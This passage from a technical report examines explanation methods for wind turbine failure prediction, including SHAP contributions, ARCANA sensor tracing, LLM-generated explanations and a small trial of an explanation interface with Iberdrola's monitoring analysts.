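The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and n is the total number of features. The value v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are fixed at this turbine's values. The SHAP value of feature i is the change in this average output when feature i is also fixed, averaged over every order in which the features could be fixed one at a time.

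Here is an invented classifier with two features, hot hydraulic oil and low power output:

| Values revealed | Average score (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.9 |
| Hot oil only | −2.9 |
| Low power only | −3.7 |
| Both | −1.7 |

Hot oil adds 1.0 if SHAP reveals it first and 2.0 if it comes second, so its contribution is 1.5. Low power adds 0.2 or 1.2, so its contribution is 0.7. The contributions and the baseline φ₀ always add up to the model's output:

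score = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ = −3.9 + 1.5 + 0.7 = −1.7

The probability of failure has risen from 2% to about 15%. Contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability, so a contribution of +1 raises a 2% risk to about 5% but a 50% risk to 73%.

The baseline is the average score over a reference set of cases, usually from the training data, and the choice of set affects which features appear as reasons. Failures made up 39% of Wang's cases. An ordinary healthy turbine has many features that lower its score relative to that mixture, and an interface would present them as protective. Most of these features would contribute almost nothing if the reference set contained only healthy turbines.

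Correcting the probabilities for the fleet's base rate moves every log-odds score by the same amount, so it changes the baseline but not the contributions. An analyst could therefore see the same strong reasons next to a probability of 80% before the correction and 4% after it.

Wang's classifiers use 318 features, so the formula covers more than 10⁹⁵ groups of features. Tree SHAP avoids trying them all by using the structure of the decision trees. Another version, KernelSHAP, works with any model but can be slow, as Zytek notes. LIME, a common alternative to SHAP, makes slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for those copies.

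### Adding up the features from one signal

Zephyr turns each signal into several features, and their contributions can point in opposite directions. Suppose SHAP gives these results for one brake temperature signal:

| Feature | Contribution | Effect on the odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +0.8 | × 2.23 |
| Mean | −0.5 | × 0.61 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | +0.1 | × 1.11 |
| Whole signal | +0.4 | × 1.49 |

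A brake that was cool for most of the week but had one sharp peak could produce this pattern. Such contradictions confused Iberdrola's analysts, and Zytek suggests showing one combined contribution per signal. This is simple to calculate because log-odds contributions can be added together. Pyreal, the software library that calculates the contributions for the interface, already does something similar when a model splits one category into several yes-or-no features.

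Adding up the contributions of each signal's features also corrects a bias in ranked lists against signals with many small contributions. A signal with 16 features that each contribute +0.05 adds 0.8 in total, but none of the 16 may make the top ten. However, contributions of +2 and −2 from one signal would add up to zero, so the signal would seem irrelevant even though the model relied on it heavily. An interface could rank signals by their totals and let the analyst open each one to see the individual contributions.

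### Why did the prediction change?

Analysts who follow a turbine for weeks also want to know why its risk has gone up or down. Wang built three comparisons for this:

| Comparison | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Two dates, one lead time | Model | Readings |
| One date, several lead times | Readings | Model |
| One target date, approached over time | Target date | Readings and model |

Only the comparison of two dates with one lead time isolates a change in the turbine. In Wang's example, the 0-day classifier gave turbine WK001 an 82.7% probability of normal operation on 10 January 2020 and 88.2% on 30 January. The risk of failure therefore fell from 17.3% to 11.8%. The interface ranks features by how much their contributions changed, and these were the top three:

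| Feature | 10 January | 30 January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variation in a brake hydraulic pressure signal | −0.259 | 0.043 | +0.302 |
| Largest loss of generation in a stoppage | 0.035 | −0.230 | −0.265 |
| Sum of the minimum values of a nacelle vibration signal | −0.189 | 0.063 | +0.252 |

Together these changes add 0.289 to the score, which should raise the risk, but the risk fell, so the other 315 features must have outweighed them. If the contributions are in log-odds, those features lowered the score by about 0.74. An analyst who read only the top of the list would think the risk had risen. A row showing the total for "all other features" would prevent this mistake.

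A feature's contribution can also change when its value does not. For example, a high oil temperature might contribute more to the prediction after the turbine becomes idle. Wang suggests investigating cases in which a contribution changes a lot but the feature values and the prediction barely change.

When an analyst compares lead times from one date, the readings are identical and only the classifiers differ. For WK001 on 10 January, Wang's seven classifiers gave these failure probabilities:

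| Lead time (days) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 17.3% | 11.6% | 43.9% | 16.0% | 30.6% | 34.2% | 26.4% |

No change in the turbine can explain the jump to 43.9% and back. SHAP can show that the 10-day classifier gave more weight to some feature, but not whether that weight reflects a real pattern or chance in training. Chance could have affected the results because Wang's settings used a random 20% of the training cases for each tree. Retraining each classifier several times with different random seeds would show how much of the variation is noise.

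Following one target date mixes the effect of new readings with the effect of changing classifiers. For turbine WK002 and a target date of 22 February 2020, the failure probability went from 14.7% to 8.0%, 6.4% and finally 9.7%. (A table in the thesis gives the lead times as 15, 10, 5 and 0 days, but the text gives 30, 20, 10 and 0, which fits the earliest cut-off date of 23 January.) Running the newer classifier on the older readings would separate the two effects. If this gave 9% in the first step, the change of classifier would account for 5.7 points of the fall and the new readings for 1 point. Each classifier also has its own baseline, so the interface would need to show the difference between baselines for the contributions to add up.

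### Similar cases, what-if changes and overall importance

Some people find a past case easier to understand than a list of contributions. Sibyl, the software Zytek used to build the interface, can search the training data for the cases closest to the current one. Which cases are closest depends on how the developer scales the features. Without rescaling, a small difference between two work order numbers could outweigh a 20 °C difference in brake temperature.

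With Wang's data, the most similar case would often be the same turbine 20 days earlier, so a useful list would show each turbine only once. If eight of the ten most similar cases failed, that would not mean an 80% risk, because failures are far more common in the training data than in the fleet.

What-if tools let a user change feature values and run the model again. Sibyl allows up to five changes at once. If a turbine's brake temperature has a maximum of 95 °C and a mean of 75 °C, and an analyst lowers only the maximum to 70 °C, the model will still return a probability, even though a maximum can't be lower than the mean. Zytek also warns that what-if results can look like advice even when the model hasn't learned causes.

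Global feature importance summarises a model over many cases, often as each feature's average absolute contribution. A few extreme cases can produce a high average. In a model of national carbon emissions that Zytek built as a demonstration, rainfall was the second most important feature, mainly because of a few very dry countries with high emissions. In a wind fleet, broken sensors on a few turbines could similarly inflate a feature's importance.

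### Tracing an anomaly to a sensor

An alert from an autoencoder needs a different kind of explanation because the model compares many signals at once. *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) uses the root mean square of all the signals' reconstruction errors as its anomaly score. One of its two wind farms had data from 240 sensors, so the score alone gives an analyst little idea which signals to check.

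The obvious next step is to rank the sensors by reconstruction error, but a fault in one part can make healthy parts look abnormal, as Chesterman noticed. ARCANA, a method that researchers developed for autoencoders on wind turbines, instead looks for the smallest correction that would make the readings look normal. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) gives the quantity it minimises:

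L = (1 − α) × ½ ‖x_corr − AE(x_corr)‖² + α ‖x_corr − x‖₁

Here x is the set of readings, x_corr is the corrected set, and AE(x_corr) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the corrected set. The first term is small if the corrected readings look normal. The second penalises the total size of the corrections and favours changing the readings of only a few sensors. The district heating study sets α to 0.8, averages the size of each sensor's correction over the alert period, and reports the three sensors with the largest averages as possible causes.

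Suppose a bearing is 4 °C too hot. The autoencoder spreads the error across several sensors, so this bearing looks 2 °C too hot and two healthy parts look 1.5 °C too cold. Lowering the bearing temperature by about 4 °C removes most of the error from all three readings, so ARCANA ranks that sensor first.

The survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) describes checks of ARCANA on turbines with known anomalies. In one, the top-ranked sensor also had the largest reconstruction error. In another, ARCANA identified relevant sensors that the errors alone had not revealed. These examples are encouraging but don't give a success rate, which would require a list of confirmed faults and a comparison with chance. For example, if one sensor out of 20 is the right answer, three random picks will include it 15% of the time.

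Even a correct trace leads only to the unusual reading, not to its cause.

### Does the explanation match the model?

SHAP contributions always add up to the model's output, but so would those in many wrong explanations, including one that attributed the whole output to a single feature. A better test is to replace the highest-ranked features with typical values and see whether the score changes more than when randomly chosen features are replaced. If it doesn't, the ranking fails to identify the features that most affect the model's score.

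When sensors are correlated, it is unclear how much credit each one should get. Suppose two brake temperature sensors, A and B, always give the same reading, and together they raise a turbine's score by 1.2. How SHAP divides the 1.2 between them depends on which sensor the model uses and on how SHAP fills in the values it has not yet revealed. It can draw those values from the reference data independently of the values already revealed, or only from cases that match them.

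| Model and method | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only A, independent values | 1.2 | 0 |
| Uses only A, matching cases | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uses both equally, either method | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The predictions are the same in every row of the table. Replacing inputs with independent values shows which inputs the model uses, but it can create impossible combinations, such as a mean temperature of 90 °C with a maximum of 60 °C. Replacing them with values from matching cases avoids such combinations, but it gives credit to a sensor that the model ignores.

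Boosted trees can also switch between near-identical features. Once a tree has used sensor A, sensor B adds little information, and a small change in the training data could reverse their roles. An analyst might then think the fault had moved when only the model had changed. Summing the contributions of strongly correlated sensors makes the explanation more stable but less specific.

Zytek argues that whether decision-makers understand an explanation may matter more than whether it follows the model as closely as possible. That is reasonable for choosing how much detail to show. But an explanation that left out work order numbers because engineers find them meaningless would also hide the best clue that the model had learned the wrong thing.

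### Does it match the fault?

*Fault detection of a wind turbine generator bearing using interpretable machine learning* (2023) compares SHAP results with the physics of heat flow. Its model predicts the temperature of a healthy generator bearing from five inputs, using EDP data from one turbine, with 2016 data for training and 2017 data for testing. On 7 June 2017, the model predicted 76 °C but the bearing reached 95 °C. The bearing failed on 20 August.

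The temperature of the generator windings influenced the predictions by far the most, which makes sense because the windings are close to the bearing and heat it. Wind speed and the air temperature in the nacelle had a moderate influence. Higher humidity lowered the predicted temperature, as the researchers expected from its effect on cooling.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen all five inputs for their role in heating or cooling the bearing, so an implausible sensor could not have ranked first. Rotational speed had little influence, although rotation causes the friction that heats the bearing. It was highly correlated with wind speed, so much of its effect may have been attributed to the other inputs. The contributions explain why the model expected 76 °C, but not why the bearing was at 95 °C.

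The explanations for the brake pad classifiers are less plausible. For turbine WK001, the feature that raised the predicted risk most at every lead time was the maximum of a signal called "WNAC_WdDir2_mean", which, judging by its name, is a wind direction. The maximum recorded wind direction has no obvious connection with pad wear. It could reflect how the sensor was mounted or calibrated, and so help the classifier recognise the turbine. SHAP may be describing the classifier correctly, in which case the problem is what the classifier learned.

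A stricter test compares contributions with a physical effect of known size. *XpertAI* (2024) does this for the power a turbine loses to yaw misalignment, when it doesn't face directly into the wind. It uses two years of SCADA data from a 2 MW turbine, about 50,000 readings after cleaning, and a small neural network that predicts power output. It compares the true loss with the loss that two versions of an explanation method attribute to misalignment. For brake pads, Iberdrola could compare the contributions with pad thickness measured at inspections.

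A feature's contribution can pass such a test even if the feature did not cause the fault. Suppose a worn pad makes the brake drag, which heats the hydraulic oil, and the oil temperature contributes +1.2. Cooling the oil would lower the predicted risk but leave the pad just as worn. A faulty pump could also heat the oil and produce an equally large contribution, even if the pad were sound. The bearing study notes that SHAP does not establish causes. Technicians can provide better evidence of causes by recording what they found and whether the readings returned to normal after the repair.

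Misplaced attributions limit systems that go straight from an explanation to a repair. *XAI4Wind* (Chatterjee and Dethlefs, 2020) links sensor signals and alarms to maintenance actions, mostly from a 179-page training manual, in a database with 537 entries and 1,059 connections. An engineer can use it to look up the actions relevant to a predicted fault. But if correlated sensors have shifted the attribution from the pitch system to wind speed, a search based on the top feature will start from the wrong signal.

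### Models that need no separate explanation

One way to avoid a mismatch between model and explanation is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few weights. Wang cites Cynthia Rudin, who argued in a 2019 paper that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An engineer can check a rule such as "raise an alert if the oil was above 80 °C for more than 5% of the week" against experience and see exactly why it triggered an alert.

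Wang gives the usual reply that many real problems need more complex models to reach high accuracy. Wang also prefers explanation methods that work with any model, so developers can change the model without rebuilding the interface.

The accuracy an operator would lose by using a simpler model depends on the task. In the bearing study, the typical error on healthy data was 1.64 °C for linear regression and 1.55 °C for XGBoost, which fell to 1.48 °C after tuning. That gap would hardly matter when detecting an anomaly of 19 °C. The gap was slightly larger in the test year, but those data include the developing fault, and a normal-behaviour model is not meant to predict faulty temperatures accurately.

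The difference was much larger for the failure classifiers that Saygı and colleagues tested on balanced data. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, reached about 70% accuracy, a single decision tree 84% and XGBoost 90%. The tree may also be hard to read, since the tuned version could be up to 20 questions deep.

Simple models don't remove the other problems. In a linear formula, weight can still shift between correlated sensors, and the model can still put weight on a work order number, even if that weight is easy to read. For brake pads, comparing a simple model with the full classifier would take little work. Pan or Wang could train a model on ten features that engineers consider meaningful and test both models on unseen turbines. If the scores were close, Iberdrola would have little reason to prefer the model with 318 features.

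### Turning contributions into sentences

A language model can turn a table of feature contributions into prose. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-part system in which both parts use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The Narrator receives the features with the largest contributions, their values and a short description of what is being predicted. It then writes a sentence or two, for example saying that a living space of 2,090 square feet raises a house's predicted price by about $16,400. The Grader scores the text, and an interface can show the original chart instead if the score is too low.

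The Grader checks whether the text agrees with the SHAP values (accuracy), covers all the features it was given (completeness) and resembles examples written by the user (fluency). A word count gives a fourth score for conciseness. Each score is out of 4, so the total is out of 16.

To validate the Grader, the researchers labelled 50 pairs of explanations and texts for accuracy and another 50 for completeness. Its labels matched theirs on 96% of each set. It identified 15 of the 16 inaccurate texts, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. The researchers had adjusted the Grader's instructions on these same pairs until agreement reached at least 95%, so it may do less well on new text.

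They then generated 2,197 texts from 169 explanations about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malware and students' results. The table shows average scores for some of the settings. The "selected" examples are system-generated texts that the Grader had rated highly.

| Examples given to the Narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
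| 5 handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.7 |
| 1 handwritten, 3 selected | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

Without examples, the texts were accurate but long-winded. Adding examples improved the style but introduced errors. An accuracy of 3.80 means that the Grader accepted about 95% of the texts. For the two best settings, however, Zytek and colleagues also report results for each of the nine sets of examples, and those accuracy scores average 3.2, or about 80%. The two groups of figures can't both cover all nine sets of examples. If the lower average is right, five other settings had a higher total.

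Some of the low scores were grading errors. The Grader gave every text in one malware set an accuracy of 0, probably because the texts used phrases such as "the larger file size" and it had no information about normal file sizes. It would make the same mistake with "unusually hot oil" unless the developer supplied the normal oil temperature range for that turbine. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still need that information.

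A language model could also easily misstate the units in a turbine alert. House price contributions are in dollars, but a brake pad contribution of +0.8 is in log-odds, and the model could describe it as 80 percentage points. Even a text with a perfect accuracy score can mislead. For example, a text about WK001's three largest changes could match every SHAP value and still leave the reader wrongly thinking that the risk had risen. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares Explingo with another way of generating such texts, on data that include credit applications, strokes and football, but it doesn't show how well they work for turbines.

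### Language models that read logs and answer questions

Other projects use language models on the maintenance records themselves. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (Malyi, Shek and Biscaya, 2025) uses them to identify failure types, infer chains of causes, compare sites and check data quality. *LLM-YOLOMS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to interpret and diagnose component faults.

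Repair notes can contain evidence that sensors miss, such as a technician's remark that a brake was dragging. But a chain of causes inferred from notes depends on what technicians wrote down, and a plausible reading of a note can be wrong. For example, a model could treat a note about a planned repair as a record of a completed one.

Saygı and colleagues added a chat assistant to their failure prediction system, which also shows SHAP and LIME charts. When a user asked about the status of the researchers' small laboratory turbine, the assistant replied that it was in a critical state and listed a microphone level of 110 dB as the first reading. This was an ordinary value for the sensor, whose readings averaged 109 and went up to 538, although a real sound level of 110 dB would be very loud. No real sound level is 538 dB, so the numbers were probably raw sensor output labelled with the wrong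 unit.

They report that the assistant replied within 10 seconds, but not how often it was right. An operator could measure its accuracy by asking it about past alerts whose causes technicians had confirmed, including some false alarms.

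## A study of analysts using an explanation interface for brake failures

Feature contributions help with a maintenance decision only if someone reads them, understands them and acts differently because of them. The MIT group studied this with two of Iberdrola's monitoring analysts, who spent 40 minutes using an explanation interface for brake pad alerts. Zytek's 2025 thesis reports what the analysts clicked on and what they said.

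### Working through "bridges"

The collaboration lasted several years. Iberdrola paid for the project and supplied the data, and one author of the 2023 workshop paper worked at ScottishPower Renewables, an Iberdrola company. The researchers interviewed one analyst for an hour to learn how decisions were made, and met a team of three analysts every week for feedback on the interface.

Zytek and colleagues call such analysts "bridges" because they connect a model's developers with the people who make the decisions, much as product managers do in software companies. A bridge knows enough about machine learning to talk to developers and enough about turbines to know what an engineer would ask. The researchers worked through bridges because decision-makers have little time to comment on prototypes, and people who have never used a model find it hard to say what they want from one.

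The drawback is that the researchers learned about the maintenance engineers' needs second-hand, from discussions with the analysts. According to Wang, the engineers want to know whether the brake pad will fail at a given time, how likely a failure is over the coming days, weeks or months, and what in the data explains a change in the prediction. No engineer took part in the trial, so its results can't show whether explanations help the person who chooses the repair.

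### Lessons from child welfare screening

In an earlier project, Zytek's group built a similar interface for a county in Colorado, where child welfare staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A model gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The staff had five to ten minutes per case and sometimes ignored the score when it differed from their own judgement.

Thirteen of them later tried the interface on simulated cases. They listed the screen of feature contributions as helpful in 92% of 73 case reviews, and the what-if screen in only 16%. They never listed the screen that ranked the model's most important features.

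The contributions screen in the child welfare tool became the model for the one at Iberdrola. Child welfare staff already spoke of "risk" and "protective" factors and liked to see them side by side. The turbine interface therefore uses the same words for contributions that raise or lower the predicted risk, and offers a side-by-side layout.

The first interface took more than six months to develop, and then nobody could commit to maintaining it. The county's IT staff did not know the framework it was written in. The group therefore turned Sibyl into a general system that developers can adapt to a new field with a short settings file. For Iberdrola, this file replaces the general term "entity" with "turbine" and marks a higher prediction as bad.

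The child welfare staff thought that a screen showing similar past cases would bias their decisions about a family, but Iberdrola's analysts asked to see similar turbines. The 2023 version of the interface included this screen. Zytek's 2025 description of the trial leaves it out without explanation.

### The screens and the requests behind them

| Screen | What it shows | What shaped it |
|---|---|---|
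| Prediction Summary | Predictions for every turbine at every lead time | Analysts wanted to find predicted failures and their dates quickly |
| Explore a Prediction | Feature contributions for one turbine and lead time | Analysts asked for a clear legend and a direct link to a plot of each feature |
| Compare Observations | Feature values, contributions and predictions for one turbine on two dates | Analysts asked to compare two turbines at the same moment as well |
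| Change over Time | The prediction and the main contributions at each lead time | Analysts reported that engineers ask why predictions change |
| Experiment with Changes | The new prediction after the user alters some feature values | The researchers brought it over from child welfare |
| Understand the Model | The importance and typical effect of each feature across all the data | Analysts asked to see average increases and decreases in risk separately |

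Analysts start with the Prediction Summary. Even 20 turbines with seven lead times give 140 predictions, so a filter hides every turbine without a predicted failure. The interface can also show the probability behind each "failure" or "normal" label, which interviews suggested would be useful. Without it, an analyst couldn't distinguish a "normal" turbine with a 44% chance of failure from one with a 1% chance.

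To examine one turbine, an analyst opens Explore a Prediction, which shows each feature's contribution as a bar, red if it pushes the prediction towards failure and blue if it pushes it away. The analyst can limit the list to one part of the turbine, such as the brake, and open a plot for any feature. The plot shows past cases as dots, placed by the feature's value and its contribution. If hot hydraulic oil has a large contribution, the analyst can see whether the predicted risk usually rises with oil temperature or only did so in a few odd cases.

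The separate averages in Understand the Model show which features raise the risk in some cases and lower it in others. These effects would cancel out in a single average.

Two more screens let users rename features and change settings such as the colours. Zytek left them out of the trial to concentrate on everyday tasks.

### Forty minutes with 20 turbines

Zytek chose 20 turbines with varied predictions over the period shown:

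| Pattern of predictions | Turbines |
|---|---|
| Failure throughout | 1 |
| Normal at first, then failure | 2 |
| Failure at first, then normal | 9 |
| Normal throughout | 8 |

The two analysts reviewed these turbines as they would in their regular work. They then answered questions about what they would report, and the software recorded their actions.

The selection gave the analysts far more predicted failures to examine than a normal day's work would. Twelve of the 20 turbines had one, while the whole fleet has about one brake pad failure a month. The turbines also came from the model's training data, where its predictions are likely to be better than on new cases. Zytek doesn't report which brake pads failed, so readers can't tell whether the analysts' decisions were right.

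Neither analyst would have sent an urgent alert based on the interface alone. Zytek had expected this because urgent alerts are rare and have serious consequences, so analysts would first check sources they know better. Their caution is reasonable with an unfamiliar model, but it means the trial has no example of the interface leading to an urgent alert.

The analysts disagreed about what to include in an ordinary summary for the engineers. The first would have left out all the explanations, and did not want to show colleagues the model's inner workings until the system was more trusted. The second would have listed the turbines with predicted failures and the components that seemed relevant, and compared those components' readings with those from other turbines at the wind farm. This analyst also wanted the interface to show how uncertain each prediction was, and why.

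The first analyst's answer shows a weakness in relying on analysts to pass explanations to engineers. If the analysts don't trust an explanation enough to pass it on, the engineers never see it, even if it might have helped them.

### Ratings and recorded use

The analysts rated each screen from 1 to 5. Both gave Prediction Summary, Explore a Prediction and Understand the Model a 5. Experiment with Changes and Change over Time each averaged between 4 and 5, so with whole-number ratings, each must have received one 4 and one 5. One analyst did not use the screen for comparing dates. Zytek counted this as a zero, so the screen could average at most 2.5, even with a 5 from the other analyst.

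These ratings are probably too generous. Zytek warns that people asked directly for feedback tend to give vague or positive answers, especially if they are long-term collaborators, and these two analysts were on the team that helped design the screens.

The recorded use shows that the analysts spent most of their time on Prediction Summary and Explore a Prediction, and much less on the screens that compare times. This surprised Zytek, whose team had expected changes over time to be a main interest. Perhaps the analysts would need these screens more after following a turbine for several weeks. In a single 40-minute session, they had no earlier prediction of their own to compare with.

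Some ratings differ sharply from those in the child welfare study. The analysts gave the overview of the model the highest ratings, while the child welfare staff never listed the equivalent screen as helpful. The analysts had experience with data science and usually have days to decide, so an interface that suits them may be a poor fit for an engineer who wants a quick answer about one brake.

The software also recorded how the analysts divided their attention between turbines. One healthy turbine, WK001, distorts the result, probably because the analysts used it to learn how the interface worked.

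| | Turbines with a predicted failure (12) | Turbines without one (8) | Turbines without one, excluding WK001 (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on explanations | 17 minutes | More than 17 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Recorded actions | 103 | 68 | 7 |

WK001 accounts for 61 of the 68 actions on healthy turbines. Leaving it out is sensible, although Zytek reports results with and without it, and the choice changes which group got more time. Without WK001, the analysts took about nine actions per turbine with a predicted failure and one for each of the others.

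The analysts evidently used the interface to investigate predicted failures, as the researchers intended, but they hardly looked for failures the model had missed. In daily work, a worn brake pad on a turbine marked "normal" would get little attention unless an alarm or another source flagged it.

### What confused the analysts

The analysts had trouble distinguishing a feature's value from its contribution. If the oil temperature varied by 3 °C and this feature contributed +0.8, the 3 °C describes the turbine, while the +0.8 describes the model's calculation. Many of the values were also summaries of summaries, so they meant little to the analysts. Zytek suggests letting developers choose whether an interface shows the feature values, the original readings or both.

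The analysts were also confused when the same signal had opposite contributions. If the brake temperature is listed as both raising and lowering the risk, an analyst can't tell an engineer whether it is a concern, so Zytek proposes one combined contribution per signal.

The analysts were also surprised that some predictions went from failure back to normal, as they did for nine of the 20 turbines. A worn pad does not recover by itself. The Prediction Summary puts the lead times side by side, so a turbine could be marked "failure" at 5 days and "normal" at 20 days. There are at least three possible reasons, and each would call for a different response:

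- The model expects the pad to fail soon and technicians to have replaced it by day 20. The analyst should act now, because the replacement won't happen unless someone orders it.
- The classifiers for the two lead times disagree by chance. The analyst should treat both predictions with caution.
- The probability has moved only slightly, from 51% to 49%, and crossed the threshold. The analyst can ignore the change.

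The labels alone don't show which reason applies. The analysts wanted a simple explanation in the Prediction Summary, without having to open another screen.

### What they asked for

The analysts wanted a measure of uncertainty and a way to mark interesting features so that they could find them again on other screens. They liked opening a feature's plot directly from a prediction and asked for more such links. They also expected to rename features if they used the interface long term.

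The analysts' request for the original signals is harder to meet for some features than for others. If the feature is the week's highest oil temperature, the interface can show the analyst the ten minutes when it occurred. A mean or a standard deviation is calculated from the whole week's readings, so the interface would have to show them all and perhaps shade the unusual ones. Zytek worries that showing every signal by default would overload people and suggests making it optional. The option would still be valuable because a graph of oil temperature lets an analyst spot a broken sensor or a brief spike that the feature's name doesn't reveal.

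The analysts also asked why some features were useful to the model at all. Feature contributions can't explain this, and Zytek suggests that language models might provide richer explanations. For a feature such as the maximum wind direction, though, a language model could probably generate a convincing physical reason for a pattern that has nothing to do with the brake.

### Evidence about the turbine or a check on the model

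Zytek meant the screens to provide information useful in itself, such as which component an engineer should inspect. The analysts mostly treated them as a way to understand and verify the model. Zytek thinks the researchers contributed to this by repeatedly calling the screens "explanations", and recommends choosing words more carefully.

The second analyst's answers give this view some support. This analyst would send engineers a list of components and a comparison of readings, and so is already using the interface as a source of evidence about turbines.

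But the analysts also had good reasons to check the model first. They would be held responsible if an alert sent a crew up a tower unnecessarily, and they had just seen predictions that appeared to contradict each other. Feature contributions also describe the model, however the interface labels them, so they are only as reliable a guide to the brake as the model is.

This second interpretation seems stronger because it explains why the first analyst wanted trust before sharing anything, why the second wanted to know the uncertainty, and why both gave top marks to the screen about the model as a whole. Better wording might help a little, but a record of correct predictions would probably help more. The researchers could test the effect of wording by showing two groups of analysts the same screens, titled "Why the model predicts failure" for one group and "Unusual readings on this turbine"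 for the other, and comparing what each group passes on.

Two people are too few to settle the question. Even if they had been a random sample of analysts, a response that both gave might be shared by as few as 16% of analysts, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval. The trial also had no comparison group. An analyst with only the list of predictions and the usual maintenance records might have made the same decisions in less time.

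### How to measure success in live use

Whether the interface improves maintenance can only become clear in real work. In 2023, Zytek and colleagues proposed three possible measures:

| Measure | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total turbine downtime | It is close to the company's real goal | Many things besides brake pads affect it |
| Brake pad failures, compared with the number of inspections | It relates directly to the decision | Failures are too rare |
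| Share of alerts that engineers investigate further | Every alert provides data | It leaves out missed failures |

They planned to collect data for one to three months and compare them with past periods of the same length and similar conditions. Failures occur about once a month, so this is too short to judge the interface by counting them. If failures occur independently at that rate and the interface has no effect, the probability of seeing none is e⁻¹, or 37%, over one month and e⁻³, or 5%, over three. Even three months without a failure would therefore barely count as evidence that the interface helps.

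If the interface halved the failure rate, a trial would have to last about 20 months to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming Iberdrola knows the old rate exactly. If it had to estimate the old rate from an equally long period before the interface was introduced, it would need about three years of data from each period. By then, the company would probably have changed the model, the turbines or both.

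In a 2025 thesis, Zytek therefore chose to measure the share of alerts that engineers consider worth investigating. The analysts' team already tracks this figure, and according to Zytek, the company has shown that it correlates well with turbine efficiency. It also gives results much sooner. With 50 alerts in each period, a rise from 50% to 70% would be unlikely to occur by chance alone.

However, the share can rise without maintenance improving. Analysts could send only the most obvious cases, or a persuasive explanation could lead engineers to investigate more alerts on healthy brakes. Iberdrola could guard against this by recording the pad thickness technicians find after each alert. Measuring pads during scheduled visits to turbines without alerts would show how many worn pads the model misses.

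Zytek mentions two other ways to evaluate a system in use. In a shadow deployment, the model makes live predictions but nobody acts on them, so the researchers can compare the predictions with what happens later. In an A/B test, some users get the interface and others don't. Child welfare supervisors disliked that idea because it would withhold possibly valuable information from half the staff. The objection is weaker for brake pads, since every wind farm would keep its usual monitoring.

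It isn't clear how much of the system was used in practice. Wang writes that the brake pad models "were deployed in production", while Zytek writes a year later that the researchers had not deployed the interface to evaluate it. Both can be true, because a company can use the predictions without the interface. Neither thesis reports results from live use, and the group does not appear to have published any by December 2026.

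### An illustrative alert screen

The screen below is an illustration with invented values, and neither MIT nor Iberdrola designed or tested it. It shows one way to meet the needs that came up in the trial.

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | Turbine 50, brake pad, data up to 06:00 on 8 March |
| Risk of failure if nobody acts | 5% within 10 days, 9% within 20 days, 12% within 30 days |
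| Uncertainty | The 30-day risk could be anywhere from 3% to 31%, because only 25 past cases had a similar estimate and 3 of them failed |
| Change since 1 March | The 30-day risk rose from 4% to 12%, mainly because the brake's hydraulic oil was hot for longer |
| Maintenance records | Pads replaced 14 months ago, no open work orders |
| Limits of the evidence | No sensor measures pad thickness, and a faulty pump could also heat the oil |
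| Decision | No action, monthly report or urgent alert, with space for the reason and for what technicians find |

A second table gives the reasons for the change, with one row per signal:

| Signal | This week | Last week | Typical turbine at this farm | Effect on the odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hydraulic oil temperature | Above 80 °C for 10 hours | 1.5 hours | 1 hour | × 2.5 |
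| Brake hydraulic pressure | Varied by 9 bar | 5 bar | 5 bar | × 1.5 |
| All other signals | – | – | – | × 0.87 |

The readings and their effects on the prediction are in separate columns, so an analyst is less likely to confuse them. The effects multiply to about 3.3, the factor by which the odds increase when the risk goes from 4% to 12%. Clicking on a signal opens its ten-minute readings for the week. Each of the three risks covers the whole period up to a given day, so the figure for a later day can't be lower than the figure for an earlier one.

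With the invented costs used earlier, a special trip is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. The estimate is 12%, but its range extends far below 10%, so the analyst might hesitate to send an urgent alert. If a crew is already going to the wind farm on Thursday, the threshold drops to 3.3%, and it makes sense to ask them to check the pads. An analyst who does not yet trust the model could leave out the prediction and tell the engineer only that the brake's oil was above 80 °C for 10 hours this week, up from 1.5 hours last week, and that the pads are 14 months old.

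## Experiments on how people respond to alerts and explanations

The trial with two of Iberdrola's analysts had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the explanations changed any decisions. Controlled experiments can, because some participants get an explanation and others do the same task without one. Researchers look for over-reliance, which is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the model more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

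### Factory workers and radiologists

One of the clearest gains from explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers approved or rejected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. All the workers saw a model's quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that the model flagged as possibly defective. The same team repeated the comparison with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion.

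Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of faulty cases that people judged correctly and the share of healthy cases they judged correctly.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
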